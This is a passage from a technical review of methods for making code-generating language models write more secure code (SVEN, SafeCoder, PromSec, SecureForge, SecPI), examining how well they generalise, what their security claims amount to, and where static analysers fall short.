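Many of the test tasks involve weaknesses that were not in the methods' training data. With beam sampling, SVEN's joint score was 51.1% on Fu and colleagues' prompts for the nine weaknesses it was trained on and 27.9% on their other prompts. Part of that gap may exist because the other prompts are harder, but there are no separate figures for plain CodeGen to check this. On BigCodeBench, the most frequent finding in one of Dai and colleagues' scans was weak cryptography, which isn't among SVEN's nine either.

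This excuses a small gain in security but not a loss of correctness, since a programmer would want a hardened model to leave other code alone. SVEN's KL loss and SafeCoder's ordinary training data are meant to ensure that.

BigCodeBench raises a different problem of fairness. Its tasks were written to test programming, so some may have no secure solution. In the task with the folder of text files, the function has to create whatever folder the caller names. The analysers' warning would go away only if the program restricted the choice of folder, but the task doesn't name a permitted location, and a program that made one up could fail the tests. If many tasks are like this, every method and the unhardened model get lower joint scores for doing what the user asked. That wouldn't explain why hardened models do worse than unhardened ones.

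With SafeCoder, the joint score fell on DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, Mistral and StarCoder, and didn't change significantly on Qwen2.5-Coder. A more specific defence of SafeCoder is that, according to its developers, it isn't meant for models that are already instruction-tuned, such as the Qwen2.5-Coder that Dai and colleagues used. But SafeCoder's developers had trained the CodeLlama, Mistral and StarCoder models themselves.

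The comparison for CodeLlama and Mistral may also be unfair. PromSec only works if a model follows instructions, and Dai and colleagues ran it on both models, so the unhardened versions were probably the ones that Meta and Mistral had instruction-tuned, with far more resources than SafeCoder's developers had. Some of the lost correctness could then come from SafeCoder's weaker instruction data rather than its security training. He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SafeCoder with the same instruction tuning minus the security examples. None of these retests included that comparison with a joint score, which would be the best way to measure how much SafeCoder reduces correctness.

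The public release of PromSec lacks a trained repair network, so a retest may have used a worse one than the original. Bandit guides PromSec's loop, yet it flagged a quarter of the programs GPT-4o produced on BigCodeBench both with and without PromSec. This suggests that the system wasn't working as intended.

The models are also all old, and most are small. Dai and colleagues chose them to match the original experiments, which is right for checking published claims, but neither the original gains nor these losses are much of a guide to current models. In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues warn against assuming that results from models like CodeGen-350M carry over to large commercial ones, and this applies to their own retest too.

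Newer work does find a trade-off between security and function, at least for simple prompts. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), which tests models on real software projects, adding general security guidelines to the prompt often led to code that didn't compile, and they didn't reliably prevent vulnerabilities. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. SecPI, which trains reasoning models to think about security, raised QwQ 32B's joint score for security and function on CWEval by 14 points over the same model without SecPI's training. CWEval checks code with tests instead of analysers.

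## Do the methods carry over to new weaknesses, languages, models and wordings?

Most of the results so far come from tests that closely match the training data. SVEN's training data covers nine weaknesses and SafeCoder's covers 25, while MITRE's catalogue lists several hundred. Programmers also use other languages and models, and describe tasks in their own words.

The easiest test is a new task that involves a weakness seen in training. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code and then gave them new scenarios for the same weaknesses. The models often still wrote more secure code than before fine-tuning, though the size of the improvement varied between languages and models.

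### New weaknesses

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev tested SVEN on weaknesses absent from its training data, using CodeGen-2.7B. For four weaknesses taken from the Copilot study, the security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1%. For 13 others, it rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. For the nine weaknesses in the training data, it rose by 33 percentage points.

The gain on the four weaknesses comes mostly from six of the 12 scenarios. One involves getting an array element, two involve hard-coded passwords, and three involve unsafe deserialisation (loading untrusted data in a format that can do harm). Most of the others changed little, and one, on file permissions, got worse by 19.9 points.

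The array scenario tests for CWE-119, which is the parent of out-of-bounds read and out-of-bounds write in MITRE's tree. SVEN's training data has examples of both, so the weakness is hardly new to it.

For deserialisation, SVEN made the model more likely to choose `safe_load` from Python's YAML library over `load`, which can be dangerous on untrusted data. The training data never calls `safe_load`, but it does contain other functions whose names start with `safe_`, and He and Vechev think this is probably why SVEN succeeded. If so, SVEN partly taught the model to prefer names that sound safe, which works only where a library's developers chose such a name.

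Across the 13 other weaknesses, SVEN clearly improved five of 17 scenarios. One of them, filtering a tag out of a web page, resembles the cross-site scripting examples in the training data. The other four involve hashing a password, setting a password in a cookie, parsing XML and fetching a user-supplied web address. These four have no obvious counterpart in the training data, so they are better evidence that SVEN's effect extends beyond the weaknesses it was trained on.

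He and colleagues ran a similar test on SafeCoder, with 15 scenarios for weaknesses missing from its data. The last column shows the gain in their main test, which covers weaknesses that SafeCoder trains on:

| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Change | Change in main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4 | 57.4 | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3 | 50.4 | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | −0.5 | +21.0 |
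| Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 67.4 | +9.7 | +26.5 |

Only Mistral-7B improved noticeably, and He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly to new weaknesses.

SVEN seems to do better on weaknesses it wasn't trained on, but SafeCoder faced a harder test. Its test used 15 of the 29 scenarios that He and Vechev had used for SVEN. The other 14 were left out because they involve weaknesses that SafeCoder trains on, including buffer overflows and unsafe deserialisation. Those 14 included seven of the 11 scenarios that SVEN had clearly improved.

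A more direct comparison is possible because He and colleagues also trained StarCoder-1B with SafeCoder's method on SVEN's data alone. Four of their Python and C scenarios test for weaknesses that SVEN's data lacks and left the ordinarily tuned model clear room to improve:

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SVEN's data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index a fixed array (C) | 57.1 | 78.7 | 93.8 |
| Choose an RSA key size (Python) | 83.0 | 82.0 | 100 |
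| Set how a program checks a server's identity (Python) | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Save an important settings file (C) | 32.3 | 29.5 | 81.4 |

Only the array task improved before the model was given examples of the weakness itself, and it is the only task whose weakness is closely related to those in SVEN's data. This result comes from one small model, but it matches SVEN's own results.

Secure-Instruct also beats SafeCoder on CWEBench mostly because its training set covers more of the weaknesses tested. Li and colleagues found a lead of only 2 to 4 points on the weaknesses that both training sets cover, compared with about 9 points for CodeLlama and 6 for Mistral on all 44.

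Nazzal and colleagues tested PromSec by removing weaknesses from the training data of its repair network. They left out command injection, then command injection and SQL injection together, and then hard-coded passwords. They report that PromSec became slightly less effective each time against the missing weaknesses and some related ones, but they show this only in charts, without giving rates. They suggest that learning to prevent command injection may also help against SQL injection, since both come from careless handling of user input. In the test that left out both, training on one could not have helped with the other.

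Even so, the results are weak evidence of what the network has learned about security. Bandit still checks for the weakness left out of training and keeps the loop running while it finds any, so the weakness is new to the network but not to PromSec as a whole. A network that mostly deletes risky code would also pass the test, because deletion works against almost any weakness. PromSec usually removed flaws by deleting code in the programs that Dai and colleagues inspected.

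### A general notion of security or familiar patterns?

The evidence mostly suggests that SVEN and SafeCoder reuse related patterns. SafeCoder's failure on password hashing may be another case of applying a familiar fix in the wrong place.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned separate copies of six small open models on the secure and vulnerable halves of SVEN's pairs. They then compared the resulting changes in the models' weights, scoring similarity from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). If training had taught the models only about security, the changes should have been nearly opposite. With SafeCoder-style training, the similarity was positive for all six models, between 0.16 and 0.58. Much of what the models learned was therefore common to both halves, such as the general style of the code.

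A training method that concentrates on the tokens where the two versions differ gave values between −0.52 and −0.73 for four of the models, and close to zero for the other two. Felix Wang and colleagues used this in a hardening method that adds the secure change to the original weights and subtracts the other one. On weaknesses missing from the training data, it raised the share of code that was both working and secure by up to 39.1 percentage points. But their four "unseen" weaknesses include CWE-119 and unsafe deserialisation, where SVEN had already improved results easily. SafeCoder's own data covers three of the four, so those three don't test how well SafeCoder generalises. *DeepGuard* (2026) also trains on SVEN's pairs and tests on 12 scenarios from four left-out weaknesses.

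Training on more weaknesses doesn't guarantee better generalisation. *Learn from Your Mistakes* reports training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on C and C++ code covering 110 weaknesses, then testing it on the 40 in CodeQL's standard benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of vulnerabilities detected in the model's code from 30 to 58, while the paper's own method, in which the model learns from its own attempts, lowered it to 26. The paper presents this as a test on unseen weaknesses, but a training set that broad may well include some of the 40.

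Leaving out one weakness at a time can't show whether a model has learned a general notion of security or is reusing patterns, because a similar weakness usually stays in the training data. A better test leaves out a whole group of related weaknesses. Hao Wang and colleagues did this for SecPI, which trains reasoning models on another model's reasoning about security. They sorted related weaknesses by hand into injection and memory safety, trained QwQ 32B on one group and tested it on the other. After training on either group, the model more often wrote working, secure code when tested on the other.

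Simple pattern reuse probably doesn't explain the transfer, since parameterised queries don't teach a model to check array bounds. SecPI more likely trains the model to look for possible weaknesses using its existing knowledge. Another SecPI experiment supports this. When the prompt for the teacher model named the relevant weaknesses, the teacher no longer had to look for them, and training on its reasoning worked much less well. However, the teacher lists possible weaknesses before ruling some out, so its reasoning about injection tasks may still have included memory errors in the training data.

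Researchers could remove every function whose name starts with `safe_` from SVEN's training data, retrain the prefix and repeat the deserialisation test. If the gain disappears, it came from the names. They could also test SVEN on tasks where the safe function has an ordinary name, or where a familiar fix is wrong.

Pattern reuse can still be useful. *SEEK* (2026) deliberately relies on it, using MITRE's tree to find known vulnerabilities of related types and add them to the model's context. On 23 tasks covering 13 weaknesses for which it had no direct example, 85.2% of single attempts produced code that worked and was secure. Some of these tasks may be easy without retrieval, so that figure doesn't show how much the retrieval helped. *RESCUE* (2025), which retrieves security guidelines in a similar way, does report the gain. On weaknesses missing from its collection, scores rose by 3.9 points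 on average, and the score for DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, rose from 56.4% to 60.7%.

### New languages

SVEN's data contains only Python and C/C++, and He and Vechev tested it only on those languages. They list its lack of coverage of other languages as a limitation. SafeCoder trains on six languages and its main test uses the same six, so those results don't measure transfer to new languages.

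However, the version of StarCoder-1B trained on SVEN's data alone does provide such a test. Some of SafeCoder's scenarios involve a weakness that SVEN's data covers, but in a language that it doesn't. The table shows those in which ordinary tuning left the security rate low:

| Weakness | Language | Ordinary tuning | SVEN's data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | JavaScript | 0 | 100 | 100 |
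| Path traversal | Ruby | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Path traversal | Java | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Command injection | JavaScript | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Command injection | Ruby | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Cross-site scripting | JavaScript | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Cross-site scripting | Go | 0 | 58 | 100 |
| Cross-site scripting | Java | 16 | 92 | 100 |

Each scenario either succeeds or fails almost completely. JavaScript has one complete success and two failures, so language alone doesn't explain the results. The outcome may depend on whether the safe solution looks like one the model has seen in Python, but the tasks also differ between languages. With examples in the language being tested, every scenario in the table reached at least 99%.

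SecPI seems to carry over more evenly. Its training tasks are all in Python, yet on CWEval tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, the share of code that was both working and secure rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points across four models. Those figures may be slightly off, because another result for these languages is identical to the one for the whole benchmark. The share of working programs that were secure rose by an average of 23.1 points across the four models, exactly the gain Hao Wang and colleagues report with Python included.

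Nazzal and colleagues tested PromSec on 100 Java prompts with two versions of the repair network, one trained on 200 Java programs and the other on Python. Both removed nearly all the weaknesses that the analyser could detect, and the resulting code was about equally similar to the original with either version.

Nazzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network transfers between languages, but it could also mean that training the network makes little difference. The network works on graphs of a program's control flow, which look much the same in Python and Java, and the language model writes the code. A Java test with an untrained network, or with none, would have helped to separate these explanations. They don't describe running PromSec on Java without the network.

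### New models

A SVEN prefix works only with the model it was trained for, so a team that switches models has to train a new one. The prefix's vectors must be the same size as the model's hidden states, and even in another model of the same size, the same numbers would have a different effect.

He and Vechev showed that SVEN's method carries over to other models, though each model needs its own prefix. They trained new prefixes for InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.3 billion), and report that both models' code became more secure. Both models had learned to fill gaps in the middle of a file, whereas CodeGen had only learned to continue text. He and Vechev left out three of the nine weaknesses, all specific to C and C++, because SantaCoder's C code often failed to compile.

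The models' ability to write working code changed little. InCoder's pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 15.7 to 16.8, while SantaCoder's fell from 13.8 to 13.2. Both models needed a KL weight of 3.2, twice the value for the smaller CodeGen models.

SafeCoder's changes to the weights also work only for the model being trained. Its developers repeated the training for each of their six models and got similar security gains each time.

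An optimised prompt is ordinary text, so anyone can give it to another model. Nazzal and colleagues optimised PromSec prompts using GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave them to Google's Bard and CodeLlama-13B-Instruct. They report that very few weaknesses remained in either model's code. This is plausible, because a PromSec prompt describes a particular repaired program in detail, and any model that follows the description should write something similar. But they give only the number of detected weaknesses, so we can't tell whether the programs still worked. A general system prompt, like those SecureForge produces, doesn't describe a specific program, so its effect may depend more on how a particular model responds to instructions.

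None of these studies reports SVEN- or SafeCoder-style training on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Felix Wang and colleagues' retest, from July 2026, uses open models with at most 7 billion parameters. SecPI uses models with up to 70 billion, but it trains them on reasoning instead of fix pairs. The likely reason for this gap is that outside researchers can't train the weights of the leading commercial models. The companies that own those models could, and He and Vechev suggested in 2023 that such developers might use SVEN. Whether a frontier model would gain much is therefore unknown. It already avoids many of the mistakes that CodeGen made, so a prefix or fix pairs would have less to correct.

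### New wordings

Pearce and colleagues had found that small changes to a prompt could make Copilot's code more or less secure. He and Vechev repeated the experiment with SVEN, using a scenario in which a web application removes an email address from a database. Their edits included spelling mistakes, tabs in place of spaces, reworded comments and a different database library. CodeGen's security rate varied across these versions, as Copilot's had, but with SVEN it stayed at 100%. He and Vechev think the prefix has a stronger influence than these details of the prompt.

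The result covers only one scenario, which tests for SQL injection. This scenario is favourable because SVEN's training data has more examples of SQL injection than of any other weakness. The experiment also didn't check whether the programs worked. On Fu and colleagues' version of the same task, SVEN often wrote queries that looked safe but weren't valid, so a steady 100% can include programs that don't work.

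By contrast, Tessa and colleagues found that changing the comments in prompts lowered the security rates of both SVEN and SafeCoder. SafeCoder's developers hadn't tested different wordings. They put every coding task into one template, which has the same opening and layout as the one they used in training.

PromSec replaces the user's prompt as it runs, so the original wording should matter mainly for the first draft of the code. Nazzal and colleagues didn't measure how much the wording matters, and in their main experiment the language model wrote the starting prompts.

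## What does each method promise, and what must hold for the promise to be kept?

People use "guarantee" to mean a proof that a flaw is absent, a rate measured on a set of test programs, or a stopping rule, such as stopping when the scanner reports no flaws. SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all offer measured rates, and PromSec also has a stopping rule, but none of them offers a proof.

### Proofs, rates and stopping rules

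A proof covers every input that a program could receive. This line of C reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the computer uses 32-bit multiplication, results of $2^{32}$ or more wrap round to smaller values. With $n = 2^{30} + 1$, the program needs about 4.3 billion bytes but allocates only 4, then writes far past the end of that memory. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for such inputs in code from seven language models. They report finding at least one such input for 1,055 of 3,500 programs.

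The solver can prove that the flaw is present by finding one bad input, but to prove it absent, it has to show that no bad input exists. The proof also depends on an accurate description of the machine. Blain and Noiseux assumed 32-bit multiplication, but on an ordinary 64-bit computer, the same line multiplies with 64 bits and the result for this input doesn't wrap round.

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ code, uses a more limited kind of proof called bounded model checking. This technique explores every path through a program, including paths no test has run, but only up to a set number of loop repetitions. With a limit of ten, it can't rule out an overflow on the eleventh repetition. Nazzal and colleagues mention earlier work that used bounded model checking to help language models repair memory errors, and note that it can't handle other kinds of flaw.

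A high security rate measured on a sample of programs doesn't guarantee that the next program will be secure. He and colleagues report "an empirical 100% security" for StarCoder-1B with SafeCoder in most scenarios, based on up to 100 programs per scenario. If 3% of a model's programs were vulnerable, it would still write 100 secure ones in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that SafeCoder "provides no formal guarantee on the security of the generated code".

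SVEN's promise to keep code working is even weaker, because its training never checks whether a program runs. The promise depends instead on the KL loss, which He and Vechev call "only an indirect proxy" for functional correctness.

PromSec's stopping rule applies to a single program, so it is more specific than an average. But if the loop stops at its limit on rounds, the final program may still contain weaknesses that the analyser has just reported. SecureForge offers only a measured rate, unless a developer also scans each program and requests a new one whenever the scanner reports a weakness.

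### From one function to ten

SVEN's best security rate, 92.3%, applies to single functions. If each of ten functions is secure with probability 0.923, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are secure is

$$0.923^{10} \approx 0.45$$

More than half of such ten-function programs would therefore contain at least one flaw. SVEN is still a large improvement, because without it each function is secure 59.1% of the time, and all ten would be secure only 0.5% of the time. For a 95% chance that all ten are secure, each function would need to be secure about 99.5% of the time.

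Flaws in real functions tend to cluster, because a model that omits a check once may well omit it throughout a project. In the extreme case, where all ten functions are secure or flawed together, the chance that all are secure would be 92.3%. The expected number of flawed functions is 0.77 whether or not the functions are independent.

Security also depends on the task. With SVEN, CodeGen wrote secure code every time when asked to list a directory, but only 48% of the time when asked to allocate a structure. At that rate, ten functions that allocate structures would all be secure about 0.06% of the time.

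The test scenarios make these mistakes easy, but most functions in an ordinary project give a programmer no opportunity to make them. Einstein and colleagues found that 22 of 203 tasks (11%) from developers' real sessions with coding agents introduced a weakness that Semgrep could detect. The 45% shows how quickly small risks add up, but it isn't a forecast for a real project.

### What silence from a scanner is worth

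All these rates are based on counting a program as secure when an analyser finds no vulnerability. In Dai and colleagues' small hand-checked sample, CodeQL found none in 40 programs, but 19 of those (47.5%) were vulnerable, compared with half of the whole sample. Accepting only the programs that CodeQL passed would have barely reduced the share of vulnerable ones.

The 47.5% figure doesn't necessarily apply to other code, because all the programs came from one model, Mistral, with one method, SVEN, on one benchmark. With only 40 programs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over 60%.

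The figure also depends on how many programs are vulnerable. Suppose CodeQL still misses 19 of every 21 flaws, but only 100 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable. It would miss about 90 of them and pass about 990 programs in total, so only 9% of the programs it passed would be vulnerable. CodeQL's miss rate also varies with the type of weakness.

The same caution applies to Blain and Noiseux's finding that CodeQL flagged none of 90 programs in which Z3 had proved a flaw. They founded a security company and were comparing CodeQL with their own tool, which had selected those 90 programs. Many of the flaws were overflows like the one above, which CodeQL's queries aren't designed to catch without evidence that an attacker controls the number.

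A scanner that misses some flaws can still be useful in a retry loop. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are secure, 30% have a flaw that the scanner catches, and 10% have a flaw that it misses. Asking for new drafts until the scanner finds no flaw lowers the vulnerable share from 40% to 10 in 70, or about 14%. Further retries can't lower this share, because the remaining flaws are ones the scanner misses.

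Lunghi and colleagues measured how far analysers' results can differ from actual security. They used analysers to guide three open models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and then assessed the code with an independent language model that they had checked against human verdicts. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to raise alerts on them, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent model's assessments showed a significant security gain in only 2.

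On SecEvalPlus, a part of CodeSecEval, Bandit and Semgrep together flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the security tests. A loop that stops once the scanner reports no problems would accept nearly all of these programs immediately. Some of CodeSecEval's tests may be unfair, so the scanners may have missed fewer real flaws than this figure suggests.

### The methods side by side

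The table includes SecureForge because it is the most developed recent method for optimising prompts. The last row gives the researchers' claims about their own methods.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec | SecureForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model's internals | Model's weights | Prompts and replies | Prompts and replies |
| Training signal | 803 fix pairs, chosen by hand | 1,268 fix pairs, 465 of them chosen mainly with CodeQL | Number of weaknesses, similarity of program graphs | Semgrep's findings, with type and line |
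| Protection of usefulness | KL loss on unchanged code | Ordinary instruction data in the same training run | Similarity to the first draft | None in the score; unit tests afterwards |
| What counts as secure | CodeQL finds no instance of the target weakness | Same as SVEN | Bandit or SpotBugs reports nothing | Semgrep reports nothing |
| Cost of training | Under 3 hours and 80 GB of GPU memory | Small addition to instruction tuning | Training a repair network | About 50 million tokens per model |
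| Cost of use | A few extra vectors per prompt | None | About 14 queries and 71 seconds per program | A longer system prompt |
| Researchers' claim | Much more secure code that works almost as often | About 30% more secure, with negligible loss of usefulness | Resolves every vulnerability at under a tenth of the cost | Up to 48% fewer vulnerabilities, with tests passed about as often |

SafeCoder's "about 30%" is slightly generous. Compared with the same models after ordinary instruction tuning, the average gain is 26 percentage points.

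SVEN, SafeCoder and SecureForge require most of their work once per model, whereas PromSec repeats most of its work for every program. At 71 seconds per program, PromSec would take about 20 hours to process a thousand programs one at a time.

### Assumptions that belong to one method

SVEN works only if small changes in token probabilities leave the program's behaviour intact. It uses the same prefix, a short sequence of vectors, for every request, so that prefix has to suit database code, memory management and everything else. Whoever runs the model must keep the prefix in place, because the model's weights are no safer without it.

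SafeCoder needs ordinary instruction data that covers the abilities worth keeping, and a developer who controls the instruction tuning. GPT-4's task descriptions must also not reveal the secure answer. If the description of the encryption example had specified a 2,048-bit key, the model could have learned to choose a strong key only when told to.

PromSec relies on its repair network to preserve what the program does, and on the language model to describe the repaired program completely. The program must also fit in the model's context window. For larger programs, Nazzal and colleagues suggest splitting the code and working only on the parts with vulnerabilities. That would make it harder to notice flaws in how the parts interact.

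SecureForge assumes that its artificial tasks resemble what developers will ask for, and its results on real sessions give this some support. Its claim about usefulness depends on tests written by a language model. Einstein and colleagues say these tests measure only one aspect of coding ability and may not be exhaustive. After optimisation, slightly more of the vulnerable programs failed their tests, though the change was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that some solutions are harder to implement securely.

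### Assumptions that the methods share

Every method depends on the analyser being right, whether it helps choose the training data, guides the search or only measures the result.

Besides missing flaws, an analyser can flag code that the task requires. Lunghi and colleagues found a clear case in BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Its specification requires the server to accept connections from other machines so that the tests can reach it, but a Semgrep rule flags this setting. The prompt told the models to put the task before the warning, but they still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. This usually left the server reachable only from its own machine. The functional tests then failed, and so did the attacks, which made the application look safer without improving its code.

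The methods also assume that somebody has already identified the weakness. SVEN and SafeCoder need collected fixes for it, and SecureForge needs coding tasks written around it. PromSec's users don't have to identify it themselves, but the developers of Bandit or SpotBugs must have written a rule for it. The methods can reduce a weakness that nobody has described yet only by luck or because it resembles a known one.

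Finally, the methods mostly treat security as a property of small pieces of code. SVEN and SafeCoder learn security from the code that a fix changes, and PromSec repairs one program at a time. SecureForge is less restricted, since a system prompt could ask for a different overall design, but it shapes that prompt using only Semgrep findings on single files.

This assumption fits many common flaws. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, analyser feedback helped most when the fix was local. For example, the rule for using a safer XML parser did more good than harm on two of the three models. The two older Qwen2.5 models often broke the program when a fix required restructuring it.

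### A missing permission check

Some flaws have a short fix that nobody can choose by looking at the code alone. This function shows a customer an invoice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s", (invoice_id,))
    return jsonify(cursor.fetchone())
```

The query is parameterised, so the function is safe from SQL injection, and visitors must log in. But any customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. If invoices are private, the query also needs the condition `AND owner_id = %s`, with the value set to the current user's ID.

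An owner check is only a few tokens long, so it would fit easily within SVEN's masks or SafeCoder's limit of 40 changed lines. It is hard to know when to add one, because that depends on the organisation's policy, which may be in another file or not written down. An accountant may need to see every invoice, and in a public price list the same check would hide products from customers. A model trained on such fixes could learn to add an owner check wherever it sees an owner column, which would be right in some applications and wrong in others.

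Missing authorisation (CWE-862) is not among the nine weaknesses SVEN covers or the 25 SafeCoder covers, so their results don't show how either method would affect it. A scanner won't necessarily catch it, because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, rules that match patterns in code can't detect missing authorisation checks or flaws in business logic.

More specialised detectors try to infer the policy from the rest of the application. If nine functions check who owns an invoice and a tenth doesn't, the tenth is worth inspecting. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), which presents such a detector, explains why ordinary data tracking isn't enough. To find an injection flaw, a tool must determine whether a value comes from an outsider, but to assess a permission check, it must also determine whose value it is. An analyser can establish that `invoice_id` reaches the query safely without establishing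 whether the invoice belongs to the person requesting it.

A similar difficulty may explain why Einstein and colleagues' optimised prompts didn't reduce missing authentication, a related flaw in which a program doesn't check who the user is.

Writing the policy down would help, but a model can still mistranslate it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a model translates written access rules into Rego, a language that software can enforce. When a rule depended on ownership, 60% of the policies the model wrote in a single attempt lacked the necessary condition. In one typical mistake, a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. Such a policy can pass every syntax check, so finding the mistake requires a test in which an unassigned nurse requests a record.
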